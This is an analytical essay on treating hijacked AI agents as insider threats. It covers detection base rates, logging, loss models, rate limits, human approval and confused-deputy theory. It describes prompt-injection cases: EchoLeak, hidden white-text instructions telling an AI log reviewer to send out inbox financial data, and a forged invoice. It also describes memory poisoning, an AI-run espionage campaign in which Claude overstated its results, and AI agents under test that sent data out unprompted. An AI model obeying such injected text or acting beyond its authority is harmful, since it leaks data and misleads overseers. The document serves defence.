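Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the event it detects is rare. Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day and attackers hijack 10 of them. A detector that flags 90% of hijacked sessions and 1% of normal ones would catch 9 of the 10 but also flag about 1,000 normal sessions. Only 9 of roughly 1,009 alerts, or 0.9%, would be real.

In general, let b be the share of sessions that attackers have hijacked, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The probability that an alert is real is

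d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Even a perfect detection rate d would add only one real alert a day and leave the 1,000 false ones. For half of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 normal sessions. At ten minutes per alert, the original 1,009 alerts would take 168 hours to review, a full working day for 21 people.

With employees, lowering f has proved difficult. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons. Normal behaviour shifts over time, so analysts have to keep adjusting the models. A model trained at one company rarely works unchanged at another. Reviewers also have to consider the person's role, current task and the data involved to tell an attack from legitimate but unusual work. The paper concludes that both fixed rules and learned models still produce far more false positives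 than analysts can review.

In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025) tested how well two language models detect insider attacks in artificial logs of human activity. They gave the models 385 log entries, four of which showed an attack, and repeated the test three times. Both models found all four attacks every time, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 also flagged about 10% of the normal entries, so only 9% of its alerts were real. GPT-4o flagged about 45% of the normal entries, and only 2% of its alerts were real.

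The perfect detection rate is weak evidence because the test contained only four attacks. A detector that misses 30% of attacks would still catch all four about a quarter of the time. Sonnet had also generated the log messages it judged. The false alarms are more informative. Attacks made up 1% of the test entries, a hundred times their share in the example above, so false alarms would outnumber real detections by far more in that example than in the test. At Sonnet's false-alarm rate, 100,000 daily sessions would produce about 10,000 false alerts.

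Knowing that someone has resigned helps a security team because it narrows the search to a smaller group in which real cases are more common. A similar clue for agents is whether the agent read anything written by an outsider. Suppose that happens in 20,000 of the 100,000 sessions, including all 10 hijacked ones. If the team looks only at alerts from those sessions, it still has the 9 real alerts, along with about 200 false ones. If it looks only at sessions in which the agent then sent something out of the company, say 2,000, there are about 20 false alerts, and nearly a third of the remaining alerts are real.

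This calculation is optimistic because it assumes the detector is wrong just as rarely in these busier sessions, which seems unlikely. The last step would also miss an attacker who wants the agent to delete files. The whole method doesn't help against users who ask an agent for data they aren't entitled to, because they can do this without any outside text. A team can narrow its search this way only if it has recorded what each agent read.

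### The closest human match

The human insider most like a hijacked agent is the manipulated employee. At the British engineering group Arup, an employee transferred $25 million to an attacker who used AI to pose as the company's finance chief. The employee had legitimate authority to start the transfer, but the attacker did not. An agent that acts on a forged instruction in an email is in much the same position as that employee.

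The remedy for Arup also resembles one for agents. TechTarget quotes Ira Winkler of the security vendor Aisle as saying that the company should have required the finance chief to approve the payment from his own account. The employee would then not have had to judge whether the voice was real.

The table compares both kinds of employee with a hijacked agent. The entries for employees describe typical cases, and most have exceptions.

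| | Malicious employee | Manipulated employee | Hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Personal gain or grievance | Wants to do the job; the attacker has the motive | Needs none; the attacker has the motive |
| Warning signs | Sometimes resignation, conflict or money trouble | Few before the deception | None in the agent's past; possibly the text it reads |
| Stability of behaviour | Habits change slowly | Normal except for the deceived act | Can change within a session and return to normal in the next |
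| Working hours | Fairly predictable | Fairly predictable | Any hour |
| Deterrence | Dismissal, prosecution, watchful colleagues | Weak, because the act seems legitimate | No effect on the agent; may affect the attacker |
| Interview after the event | Possible, but the person may lie | Often a useful witness | Explanation unreliable, but investigators can rerun the session |
| Attribution | Account, device and physical traces lead to the culprit | Traces lead to the employee, not to the attacker | Traces lead to the agent or its user; the attacker may appear only in what the agent read |
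| Number of copies | One | One, though an attacker can deceive many people | Often many, which the same text may hijack |

A misused agent differs most clearly from a manipulated employee in what happens after the attack. An attacker can deceive an employee in a single phone call, just as an email with injected instructions can misdirect an agent in a single session. But the employee usually remembers the call, and may later become suspicious, warn colleagues or refuse the next request. An agent that keeps no memory between sessions starts the next session with no memory of the attack, so it behaves normally again, reports nothing, and can be misdirected by the same email a second time.

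Behavioral baselines for people often rely on a lasting change. The Sunday downloads continued for two years, so there were about a hundred opportunities to notice them. The hijacking of an agent may consist of one tool call among thousands of normal ones, and its records from the next day will show nothing wrong.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document that an agent retrieves in a routine web search can corrupt its long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. Neither session may contain a detectable anomaly. A security team that examines only the later session would find a harmful action but none of the attacker's text, and could mistakenly conclude that the agent was acting on its own goals.

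Deterrence depends on people fearing consequences and knowing that someone may be watching. Gardner and colleagues report that some insiders have admitted that working from home made misconduct easier because no colleague could see them. The guide also recommends requiring two people for critical tasks, since employees are less likely to act maliciously if they need a colleague's help. A second agent running on the same model doesn't provide the same protection, because the text that misled the first may also mislead the second.

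An attacker who misuses an agent by sending it a malicious email also leaves no physical traces, since the sender never has to come near the agent or log in anywhere. One former contractor in the guide, by contrast, used a restaurant's internet connection to delete her old employer's servers, and investigators identified her through purchases she had made there at about the same time.

Unusual behavior can be easier to spot in an agent than in an employee when many copies of the agent do the same job. Employees all work a little differently, but a hundred agents with the same model, instructions and tools differ only in what they read and in the random choice of tokens. If one of them starts sending files to a new address, comparing it with the others is a very good way to notice. But if all hundred read the same poisoned document, they all change together and none stands out.

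### What carries over from employees to agents

The Mimecast executive in TechRadar argues that companies should extend their insider programmes instead of inventing a new category. In this view, baselines still work because a hijacked agent departs from its usual pattern just as a compromised employee does. Reviews of who has access to what also still work, as does *offboarding*, the procedure for removing a departing employee's access.

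The case for offboarding is particularly strong. TechTarget reported on a talk at the RSAC 2026 security conference in which Rob Juncker, also of Mimecast, described an employee who had given an agent their own login to gather research. The agent went through the company's entire file store and copied it to an outside storage account. The employee then left, but nobody disabled the login, and the agent kept running. Security tools eventually caught it because it made more calls and processed more text than a person could.

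Human insiders have used the same gap. Gardner and colleagues describe a network engineer who, before his company fired him, created a remote-access token in the name of an invented employee. He later persuaded the IT department to activate it and used it to delete the company's systems. A list naming a living owner for each account would have helped in both cases.

Juncker's story is weaker evidence for baselines, because he mentions no attacker and an agent that copies everything it can reach is among the most conspicuous forms of misuse. An attacker who wants one contract can have the agent fetch only that contract, which would be less conspicuous.

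In *The Insider Threat That Doesn't Sleep*, a post from the monitoring company Splunk, Sharad says that agents may behave like neither the people nor the scripts that security teams are used to. An agent works at any hour and much faster than a person, so judging it by human standards may produce a flood of false alarms. A script repeats the same steps, so a team can treat any deviation as suspicious, but an agent may choose different steps for the same request. Sharad concludes that the familiar method still applies once a team can see the agent's tool calls, the resources it uses and the order of its steps. The post advertises training sessions that end with Splunk's product catching a simulated attack.

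The company QA is more doubtful in a sponsored post on the website of ISACA, an association for IT security and audit professionals. It points out that insider programmes assume a person who keeps fairly regular hours, has a known role and can explain an action when asked. It argues that agents meet none of these assumptions, and that a company can't even establish which agent did something if its agents have no identities of their own.

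A more basic objection is that permitted actions can cause harm. The Mimecast executive concedes that access controls don't show a company what happens within the limits they set. Chu adds that a combination of authorised actions can cause harm even if no single one would. In EchoLeak, Copilot searched an employee's files and wrote an answer, as it routinely did, so a baseline of how often it opened files would have shown nothing unusual.

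Even when an action is permitted, its details may help show whether it is legitimate. In the EchoLeak attack, the assistant's answer contained an image address with company data in it. The address belonged to an approved Microsoft service, but a monitor that compared outgoing addresses with earlier ones could have flagged it as unusual. A refund to an account that the customer has never used is another clue, though a weak one, because honest customers change banks.

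How well monitoring for unusual behavior works depends largely on how narrow the agent's job is. An agent that reads invoices and enters them in one accounting system may use three tools and send data to two destinations. Its baseline can be tighter than any employee's, so a first attempt to send an email would justify an immediate alert. An office assistant that answers any question for 5,000 employees has no comparable routine, so monitoring can flag legitimate new tasks and miss a hijacked session that resembles one.

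Access reviews and offboarding carry over to both kinds of agent because they deal with who owns an agent and what it may access, which a company can find out without predicting the agent's behaviour. But they don't detect a hijacking, because a hijacked agent has a current owner and valid permissions.

### What tests of detection have shown

Anyone claiming that baselines catch hijacked agents needs to give a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, both from agents doing ordinary work. Neither the Mimecast executive nor Sharad gives them. Gelman and colleagues used log entries that imitate human activity, and the models assessed each entry separately, so the results provide little evidence about sequences of tool calls.

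The defence MELON compares an agent's tool calls with those of a second run without the user's request. It needs no history of the agent's behaviour, so it avoids the problem of finding a stable baseline. But the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues got past it most of the time.

The reviewing agent that Safin and colleagues tested failed in the opposite way. It rejected about half of the safe tasks when the agents' material included a forged claim of approval. Every task in that test involved the forged claim, so the same rate shouldn't be expected in ordinary work. The result suggests that a detector may react to the presence of an attacker's text when it should react to the agent obeying it. A security team wants to know about both, but only the agent's obedience calls for an urgent response.

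Chu reports that none of the benchmarks in a survey of 116 papers, which runs to April 2026, tests attacks that begin in one session and take effect in another. One person classified all the papers and the search left out industry reports, so such tests may exist elsewhere.

Because real attacks are rare, useful experiments also need many normal sessions. If a detector raises no false alarms in n normal sessions, its true false-alarm rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. The example with 100,000 sessions requires a rate below about 0.01%, and to show that, researchers would need about 30,000 normal sessions without a false alarm. Gelman and colleagues' test had 381 normal entries, so even no false alarms would only show that the rate was below about 0.8%.

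### What a log must hold

Even if nobody notices a hijacking at the time, a company will want to know afterwards whether an outsider misled its agent or an employee gave the order. The tool call doesn't answer this. Suppose an agent has emailed a customer list to an unknown address. The call contains the list and the address, and it looks the same in each of these cases:

| What happened | The user's prompt | What the agent read | The user's own rights |
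|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider hijacked the agent | Asks for something else, such as a summary of the inbox | An email with an instruction to send the list | Cover the list |
| An authorised user stole the list | Asks the agent to send it | No such instruction | Cover the list |
| A user without access obtained it through the agent | Asks the agent to send it | No such instruction | Don't cover the list |
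| The agent made a mistake | Asks for something else | No such instruction | Either |

To tell these cases apart, investigators need a log of what the agent read, the prompt, the call with all its values, and the person the agent was serving for each action. These records are of little use if investigators can't connect them. If a database records only a shared service account and the chat system records only the user, investigators need a session identifier that appears in both.

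An agent's log has to include calls the user never saw and documents the agent fetched but didn't mention. A transcript of the conversation isn't enough, because an agent can leak data and still give the user an ordinary answer, as in the *Silent Egress* experiments.

The log must also record where each piece of text came from. In SearchLeak, the attacker wrote the prompt and the victim only clicked a link, so a record of the prompt alone would incriminate the victim. A dishonest employee could also upload a document with hidden instructions, ask the agent to summarise it and then claim that an outsider had hijacked the agent. Investigators would need to know who added the document and when.

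Even a complete log shows only that the agent read an instruction before it acted, not that the instruction caused the action. Investigators would ask an employee why they acted. They can also ask a model, but its answer is new text generated from whatever is in its context, which may include the attacker's instructions. In EchoLeak, for example, the attacker's email told Copilot never to refer to that email.

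Investigators can instead rerun the session, which is impossible with a person. They give the same model the same input with and without the suspicious email, using simulated tools so that nothing leaves the company. They have to repeat both versions several times because the software picks tokens partly at random. If the agent sends the list in most runs with the email and in none without it, the email is very probably the cause. This test requires a log of the model's exact input and settings, and the developer must still offer that version of the model.

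Such detailed logs contain copies of employees' emails and questions, and often of the confidential files that the company wanted to protect. Gardner and colleagues remind organisations that European data-protection law requires them to collect only what they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. But an investigation into a poisoned memory may depend on a document that is weeks or months old. A company could keep the full text for a short period and then only a fingerprint of each document. Investigators could later use the fingerprint to check whether another copy matched the original, but not to recover the text.

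The number of sessions also makes the logs hard to review. Ciocarlie and colleagues propose using AI agents for this, since they can consider a user's role and task and explain why an event looks suspicious. But a log of everything an agent read also contains any instructions an attacker planted in that material. According to TechTarget, Juncker's conference talk described an email with white text on a white background, addressed to any AI tool analysing it. The hidden text described the email as harmless and contained instructions to search the user's inbox for financial information and send it to an outside address. An agent that reviews logs needs only to read them and raise alerts. If it can also open mailboxes and send messages, a text like this could turn it into the next confused deputy.

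## What changes when access runs at API speed

Investigators can use a log to explain a hijacking afterwards, but by then the attacker may have everything the agent could reach. How much the attacker gets depends partly on how fast the agent works. Agents usually reach other systems through an *API* (application programming interface), a set of requests that one program can send directly to another without using screens made for people. An employee may open a few hundred customer records in a day, while an agent using an API may be able to read that many in under a minute.

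### What a theft costs a person

*Investigative friction* is the time and effort a person needs to find, reach and gather information, and the risk of being detected while doing so. Few companies plan it as a safeguard, but it limits what an employee can steal before somebody notices. The table breaks a data theft into five steps. The entries for a person are rough estimates for ordinary office work.

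| Step | A person | An agent with search and bulk queries |
|---|---|---|
| Learn where the data is | Hours or weeks of browsing, or questions that colleagues may remember | One search across everything it may read |
| Gain a reason to open it | An access request, a suitable assignment or an excuse | Nothing, because it already has access and a user's task to explain its activity |
| Open it | Seconds or minutes per record, often with a log entry for each | Many records per request, sometimes with one log entry for all of them |
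| Gather it | Copying and sorting, often into a conspicuously large file | Minutes, including the sorting |
| Move it out | A flash drive, an email, an upload or a stack of paper | Still necessary, through whatever channels the agent has |

The first two steps shrink the most. The EchoLeak researchers didn't need to know what the victim's company had or where it kept it, because in their email they just requested the most sensitive information available. A human thief who knew that little would have had to look around first, and might have had to ask for access.

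The time saved on opening records is less specific to agents. The financial analyst in Gardner and colleagues' guide copied 20,000 mortgage applicants' records on each Sunday visit, so he already had a fast way to take them, and an agent would have saved him little time. An agent saves more when the valuable material is scattered across thousands of emails and documents, because a person has to read those to find out which ones matter.

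Moving the data out remains an obstacle. Human insiders often use ordinary cloud services to do it. In June 2024 the security company Darktrace noticed unusual activity on the account of a customer's former employee. Darktrace's *Bytesize security insider threats in Google Workspace* describes this as an attempt to steal data through a service the customer trusted. Zaharka's *Bytesize security examining an insider exfiltrating corporate data* describes how an insider moved files from a server in Singapore to Google's cloud. Both are a vendor's accounts of its own product's successes, but they show why outgoing transfers are a good place for security teams to look.

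For an outsider who hijacks an agent, getting the data out can be the hardest step. The EchoLeak attack had to send data out in an image address, which holds only a limited amount of text. An outsider, unlike an employee, also has to get instructions in front of the agent. But someone who wants the agent to delete files or make a payment has no data to gather or move, so very little slows them down.

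### A model of the loss

The *response window* is the time from the first harmful action until someone or something stops the next one. If an agent can reach N records and reads them at a steady rate, then

loss = min(N, rate × response window)

The loss is whichever is smaller, the number of records available or the number the thief has time to read.

Suppose a company has 50,000 customer records and takes four hours to stop a theft. An employee who opens 120 records an hour gets 480 in that time. An agent that reads 20 records a second gets all 50,000 in about 42 minutes. The employee would need more than 400 hours, or about ten working weeks, to read them all.

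To limit the loss through the agent to 500 records, the company could stop it within 25 seconds (500 records ÷ 20 per second), or keep the four-hour response window and cap the agent at 125 records an hour. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that a fast agent changes which improvements are worth making. Cutting the response window from four hours to one would reduce the number of records the employee could take by three quarters, but it wouldn't reduce the agent's total, because the agent would finish within the first hour.

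| Response window | Employee, 120 an hour | Agent, 20 a second | Agent capped at 125 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20 | 12,000 | about 21 |
| 1 hour | 120 | 50,000 | 125 |
| 4 hours | 480 | 50,000 | 500 |
| 67 days | about 46,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The last row assumes that the employee works eight hours a day, five days a week, and that the agent never stops. Its 67 days are the average time organisations took to contain an insider incident in 2025, down from 81 days in 2024, according to Ponemon Institute's *Lessons learned from the 2026 global cost of insider risks* (2026). The 2025 average comes from a study of 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations, described in Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), which the monitoring company DTEX sponsored. DTEX's press release about the study, *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026), gives 86 days for 2023.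 Organisations contained only 13% of incidents within 30 days.

Time to contain isn't quite the same as the response window, because a thief may finish on the first day and the company may then spend two months cleaning up. The study also covers negligent employees, who cause most of the incidents. Still, if a company's response window really were 67 days, the employee would get nearly everything, as the agent would. An agent's speed therefore matters most at companies that already respond within hours, because it can undo most of the benefit of responding that quickly.

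Even an hour may be too long to contain an incident, since an agent reading 20 records a second gets through 72,000 in that time. On 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, and it reports containing the incident within roughly an hour of discovery. Agents under test had acted without any attacker steering them, so this wasn't a confused deputy case, but it gives an idea of how quickly a specialist security team can respond.

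The rate in the model has to be that of the slowest remaining step. If the agent can read 20 records a second but the only way out carries one a second, the company loses one a second. The model also assumes every record is equally valuable, though an attacker who wants one contract has succeeded as soon as that contract leaves. A short window or a low cap is unlikely to prevent that.

### How fast agents have worked

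The evidence on real speeds comes mainly from two sources, and neither concerns a confused deputy.

One is a set of tests published in June 2026, DTEX's *Detecting Claude Cowork Insider Threat Activity*. Claude Cowork is an Anthropic agent that works with the files and applications on a user's computer, and a feature called Dispatch lets the user give it instructions from a phone. The advisory describes two tests in detail:

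- The agent opened Salesforce in the user's browser, where the user had already logged in, and had Salesforce's own AI summarise sales that the company was at risk of losing. It then pasted the summary into a draft email in Outlook. This took 24 minutes.
- The agent packed selected files into an archive and transferred it through the Cowork app. This took 10 minutes.

DTEX's tests don't fully support its conclusion that an agent directed from a phone can find data, gather it, send it out and cover its tracks in under half an hour. The first test ended with an unsent draft, and the advisory says the researchers did not aim to complete a whole insider attack sequence. In CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat*, Alex Desmond of DTEX puts the times at 30 and 10 minutes and says the same kind of activity took "a couple of hours" six months earlier. But the advisory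 gives no timings for a person, so it doesn't establish how much faster the agent was. Somebody familiar with Salesforce might well have produced that summary and pasted it into an email in less than 24 minutes.

The agent made a difference by saving the employee time. Each test needed only a simple instruction, after which the employee could have done something else. The agent was slow because it used a browser and had to work out which button to press from a description of each page. Its rate was far below 20 records a second, which shows that two agents with the same access can work at very different rates depending on how they connect to the data.

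In both tests, the user directed the agent to material the user was allowed to open, so the tests represent a dishonest employee with a new tool. An outsider who hijacked the same agent might reach similar speeds, but DTEX didn't test prompt injection. DTEX sells software for detecting this activity.

The other source, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes real attacks by a group that Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. At the peak of the attacks, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second.

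Anthropic's public announcement originally gave the request rate as "thousands of requests per second", which the company corrected the next day. The two figures differ by roughly a factor of a thousand, so it's worth checking which one a later account uses.

One request may return thousands of records or none. Two requests a second, each returning ten records, would reach the example's 20 records a second, so that rate is a modest assumption for an agent that has already found the right database. The 42 minutes in the model cover only reading the records, and finding the database takes additional time. In the report's example of a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours to log in with stolen credentials, map the database, download the results and sort them by value.

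The attackers told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and it used credentials it had stolen during the attack. Nobody had given it legitimate access to the victims' systems, so this wasn't a confused deputy case. Anthropic says human hackers could not have matched the speed. That is plausible for several requests a second, but its report contains no measured comparison for the work as a whole.

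### When speed is not the limit

Very fast access can give an attacker away. The agent in the example reads 600 times as fast as the employee, and a simple counter would detect this within seconds. If software suspends the agent at 500 records and the suspension takes effect five seconds later, the company loses about 600 records instead of 50,000. This works only if the suspension doesn't wait for a person and the agent's normal work is much slower than the theft. It also fails if a single query can return the whole table, because the data leaves the database before the counter registers anything unusual.

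Employees' normal work habits can also hide signs of misuse. CyberScoop points out that a company may see downloads from SharePoint without finding them unusual. Desmond's example is an employee who always copies sensitive files to a laptop to work on them. An agent on that laptop then has all of the files, and nothing about the downloads was out of the ordinary. In the espionage campaign, the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection, but only after the group had launched its attacks.

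Agents can also leave better records than people do. An employee who photographs a screen may leave no trace in any system, but every request an agent makes passes through software that can log it. DTEX found that the messages between Cowork and the model contained the agent's step-by-step reasoning almost word for word. The chain of programs that led to an action often showed whether the agent or the user had started it.

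The same tests also revealed gaps. DTEX could not see the instructions typed on the phone or directly establish which files the agent had read. Windows attributed the creation of the archive to its own core rather than Cowork. If a company approves Cowork for general use, the recognisable chain of programs appears all day and no longer points to anything suspicious.

Good records also do little to speed up the response unless software examines them as they arrive. In May 2026, the NCSC similarly said that problems are harder to spot when an agent acts faster than people can review its actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

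An attacker who knows about the counter can go slowly. An agent that reads 100 records an hour is slower than the employee, but it can work through the night and finish all 50,000 in three weeks. Going slowly is riskier for an outsider because many agents start each session afresh, so the attacker's text has to reach the agent repeatedly, and each attempt gives somebody another chance to find it. The risk is lower if the attacker can plant an instruction in the agent's long-term memory or in a scheduled task.

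The Instagram account recoveries are the clearest case where speed hardly mattered. According to Meta, they went on for 44 days and affected up to 20,225 people. Spread evenly, that is about 19 accounts an hour, far below the employee's 120 records. At that pace, responding within four hours would have limited the damage to fewer than 80 accounts. The real pace was probably uneven, since instructions spread widely on the last day, but for most of the six weeks Meta's problem was that it hadn't noticed the recoveries. Looking earlier at complaints from people who had lost their accounts would have helped much more than a stricter limit on the assistant's speed.

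### Rate limits and quotas

If speed removes friction, a company can put some back. A *rate limit* restricts how much an agent may do in a short period, such as an hour, and a *quota* restricts the total over a longer one or for a whole task. The cap of 125 records an hour looks simple, but the details determine whether it works:

- It has to count records. A limit on requests has little effect if one request can return 10,000 records.
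- It has to cover any 60 minutes. If the count resets on the hour, a four-hour theft that begins at 12:59 falls into five separate hours and can take 625 records.
- It has to cover all copies of the agent together. Ten copies with separate limits can take 1,250 records an hour.
- It needs a quota alongside it. An agent that stays at 125 an hour still finishes the 50,000 in under 17 days. A quota of 2,000 a month would stretch that to more than two years.

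These controls belong in the database or in software in front of it, because an attacker who can get a model to steal records can also get it to ignore a limit in its instructions.

A cap of 125 records an hour can slow legitimate work severely. It limits the agent to roughly the speed of one employee, so a report that needs all 50,000 records would take 400 hours. If 300 employees share an assistant and each needs ten records an hour, the assistant must retrieve 3,000 an hour, which is 24 times the cap. The company could instead give each employee a separate allowance of 125. Normal work would then continue, and hijacking one employee's session would yield no more than 500 records in four hours. But an email that hijacked 40 sessions at once could take 5,000 records in an hour.

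Large reports often don't need a large allowance. If a manager wants the average order value, the database can calculate it and return one number, so the agent reads no individual records. For work that does need every record, a fixed program may be better than an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK helped write, advises organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks because the alternatives may carry less risk. A script that produces the same report every night can run at full speed, and an instruction in a customer's email won't change what it does.

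### Delays on irreversible actions

Rate limits don't help much when a single action does the harm. One large payment to a thief stays within any sensible hourly limit on the number of payments. Delaying the payment is more useful. If payments to new accounts wait 24 hours and the company normally notices fraud within four, it normally has at least 20 hours left to cancel the payment. The system can delay deletions too, by hiding files at once but keeping them recoverable for a month.

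The delay has to be longer than the response window, and somebody has to have a reason to look during it. A payment held for a day in a queue nobody checks can still be stolen. The person who would lose by the action is often best placed to notice it. At Instagram, waiting a day before a new email address took effect, and notifying the old address, would have given many owners a chance to object. It would also have kept honest owners out of their accounts for another day, and it would not have helped those who could no longer read the old mailbox.

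Delays suit actions that are rare and seldom urgent, such as adding a supplier's bank account. They don't suit reading, because an assistant that takes an hour to open an email is useless. But a company can't recover a secret once somebody outside has read it, so one compromise would be to briefly hold messages to addresses the company has never written to. This would annoy sales teams that constantly write to new contacts.

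### Human approval

The five countries' joint guidance also recommends human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. Approval prevents harm only if the person asked has the time and information to refuse.

Suppose a shop's agent proposes 1,000 refunds a day, one of them fraudulent. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each takes more than eight hours, which is a full-time job for one person. After hundreds of honest refunds, the reviewer has good reason to expect the next one to be honest too and may start approving them without reading. This is *approval fatigue*. It happens because real attacks are rare, which is also why insider detection produces so many false alerts. At three seconds per refund, the reviewer would finish in 50 minutes but would hardly have time to compare each account number with the customer's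 record.

If the shop asks for approval only when the refund goes to an account the customer hasn't used before, there may be 20 cases a day. The reviewer can spend two minutes on each and finish in 40 minutes. This approach depends on choosing the cases well, because a thief can avoid review by finding a harmful action the rule doesn't cover.

The attackers in the espionage campaign had their own approval steps and made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. In the database example, a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing two to six hours of Claude's work and then approved what to take. So a few well-placed approvals need not slow an agent much. But the attackers relied on Claude's reports, and Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work.

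A company's reviewer has a harder job if the agent may be hijacked, because the attacker's text can also influence the explanation the agent writes for the reviewer. The approval screen should therefore take the refund amount and account directly from the tool call and show them next to the customer's usual account. A summary of why the refund is justified adds little and may mislead.

### The NCSC's guidance and automatic stops

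The NCSC published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took actions nobody had approved. Formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the advice distinguishes three arrangements: people can approve actions before they happen ("in the loop"), watch and intervene ("on the loop"), or let the agent run without review ("out of the loop"). For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends human oversight, technical controls, and a named person or group responsible for the agent.

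A person watching an agent can prevent harm only if they have time to respond. In the example, someone watching the uncapped agent has 25 seconds to understand what is happening and stop it before the loss passes 500 records, compared with four hours if the agent is capped at 125 records an hour. The measures in Turner's account include proxies (programs that stand between the agent and the network) that can require manual approval for connections outside agreed limits, but no cap on the number of records an agent may read. Companies that rely on people to watch fast agents would need to add such a cap.

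The NCSC also suggests running agents during office hours first, and extending this to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. This too works better with a cap, because the uncapped agent takes everything in 42 minutes, which is probably too fast for even the day shift to catch. Under the cap, a theft that nobody notices for 14 hours overnight takes 1,750 records, compared with 500 in a four-hour daytime window.

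Organisations should be able to halt an agent immediately, and Turner notes that stopping the agent's own program may not be enough. They may also have to cut its network access and its connection to the model. For the fastest agents, software would have to do this without waiting for a person, so a false alarm could interrupt legitimate work before anyone had reviewed it.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, says in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* that attackers can let automated tools act freely, but defenders who do so risk breaking the systems they protect. Automated defence may therefore struggle to keep up. The NCSC's answer is to estimate the risk of each defensive action and automate the least risky first.

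Pausing a single agent session seems a good candidate, because a false alarm delays the user's task by only a few minutes. With the detector from the earlier example, a company would interrupt about 1,000 legitimate sessions a day. That may be acceptable if users can quickly confirm what they wanted and resume, whereas spending ten minutes of an analyst's time on each alert was not. Shutting down a shared assistant would be much more disruptive, because it would stop work for everyone who uses it. An attacker who learned what triggers the shutdown could also cause one on purpose.

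## Keeping the agent's authority separate from the attacker's request

Caps, delays and automatic stops limit what a hijacked agent can do, but they apply equally to the user's requests and the attacker's. To block only the attacker's, a system has to avoid using the user's authority to carry out the attacker's choices. Hardy proposed capabilities for this purpose. They would have protected Tymshare's billing file, but they stop only some confused deputy attacks, and probably not the ones that matter most for AI agents.

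### A formal definition

Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, give what they believe is the first formal definition of a program that is free from confused deputy attacks. In their model, a program consists of pieces that run one after another, each with the authority of some principal. One piece is blank. The attacker can fill it with any commands, which run with the attacker's own authority, and wants to change certain protected locations in memory. The program is free from confused deputy attacks if, whatever commands the attacker chooses, at least one of these is true of each location:

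1. The location ends up with the same content as it would have had under any other commands, so the attacker has no control over it.
2. The attacker could have written that content there directly, using only their own authority, so they had no need of a deputy.

Tymshare's compiler fails on both counts, because the user's commands affected what it wrote to the billing file, and the user could not have written to that file directly. The definition covers only writing, so it fits a payment or a deletion better than a leak.

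The Tymshare user told the compiler which file to write to, which Rajani and colleagues call *explicit designation*. Capabilities stop this, as in Hardy's repaired compiler. In *implicit designation*, the deputy already holds the reference and the attacker influences how the deputy uses it. For example, a web server may copy a visitor's input into a protected database, or a program may write either 41 or 42 to a protected location depending on a yes-or-no value that the attacker can set. Capabilities don't stop either attack, because the deputy is entitled to its reference and the attacker never supplies one. Capabilities would prevent every attack only if privileged code never held a reference to anything the attacker wanted to change. Rajani and colleagues concede that this restriction would make their language useless for almost all practical purposes.

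They therefore turn to *provenance tracking*, which records the sources that influenced each value. The system labels every value with the least trusted principal whose data went into it, and refuses to write a value with the attacker's label to a protected location. A simple version follows values as the program copies them. This catches the web server, but not the choice between 41 and 42, because the program supplies both numbers. The full version also labels each stretch of the program that runs only because of the attacker's data, so it catches that choice as well. Rajani and colleagues prove that full tracking prevents every confused deputy attack in their language.

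Full tracking also stops harmless programs. In one example with no attacker, the system halts a program because a less trusted value decides what the program writes to a more trusted location. Some influence is legitimate, as when a customer's program determines the amount on the customer's bill. To allow for this, a programmer can *endorse* a piece of the program, which exempts it from the check, but the proof then doesn't cover that piece.

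### An invoice with a different bank account

Suppose Tom asks his assistant to summarise today's email and pay the roofer's invoice. The roofer has emailed the genuine invoice, which gives the roofer's bank account. An attacker has sent another email that claims the roofer has changed banks and gives a different account. That email also contains a hidden instruction to forward Tom's inbox to an outside address.

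Rajani and colleagues studied ordinary programs, so applying their work to agents is an inference, but both attacks look like implicit designation. The assistant can already read the inbox, send messages and pay from Tom's account. The attacker's text influences which of these permissions it uses, and with what values, but grants no new ones. Even making every payee a capability wouldn't help much, because the attacker has every right to hand out a reference to their own bank account. The attacker lacks the right to take money from Tom's account, and the assistant supplies it.

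Provenance tracking fits the problem better but is hard to apply to a language model. Every token the model produces may depend on everything in its context. Once it has read a stranger's email, all of its output would have to carry the stranger's label, including the payment that Tom asked for. The practical remedies therefore divide the work so that the component that chooses the actions doesn't read the stranger's text.

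### Dropping the model's privileges

The simplest remedy is a rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's level. David C of the NCSC takes this rule from a discussion on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. He argues that nobody would give random outsiders access to privileged tools, so a model that reads emails from them shouldn't have that access either.

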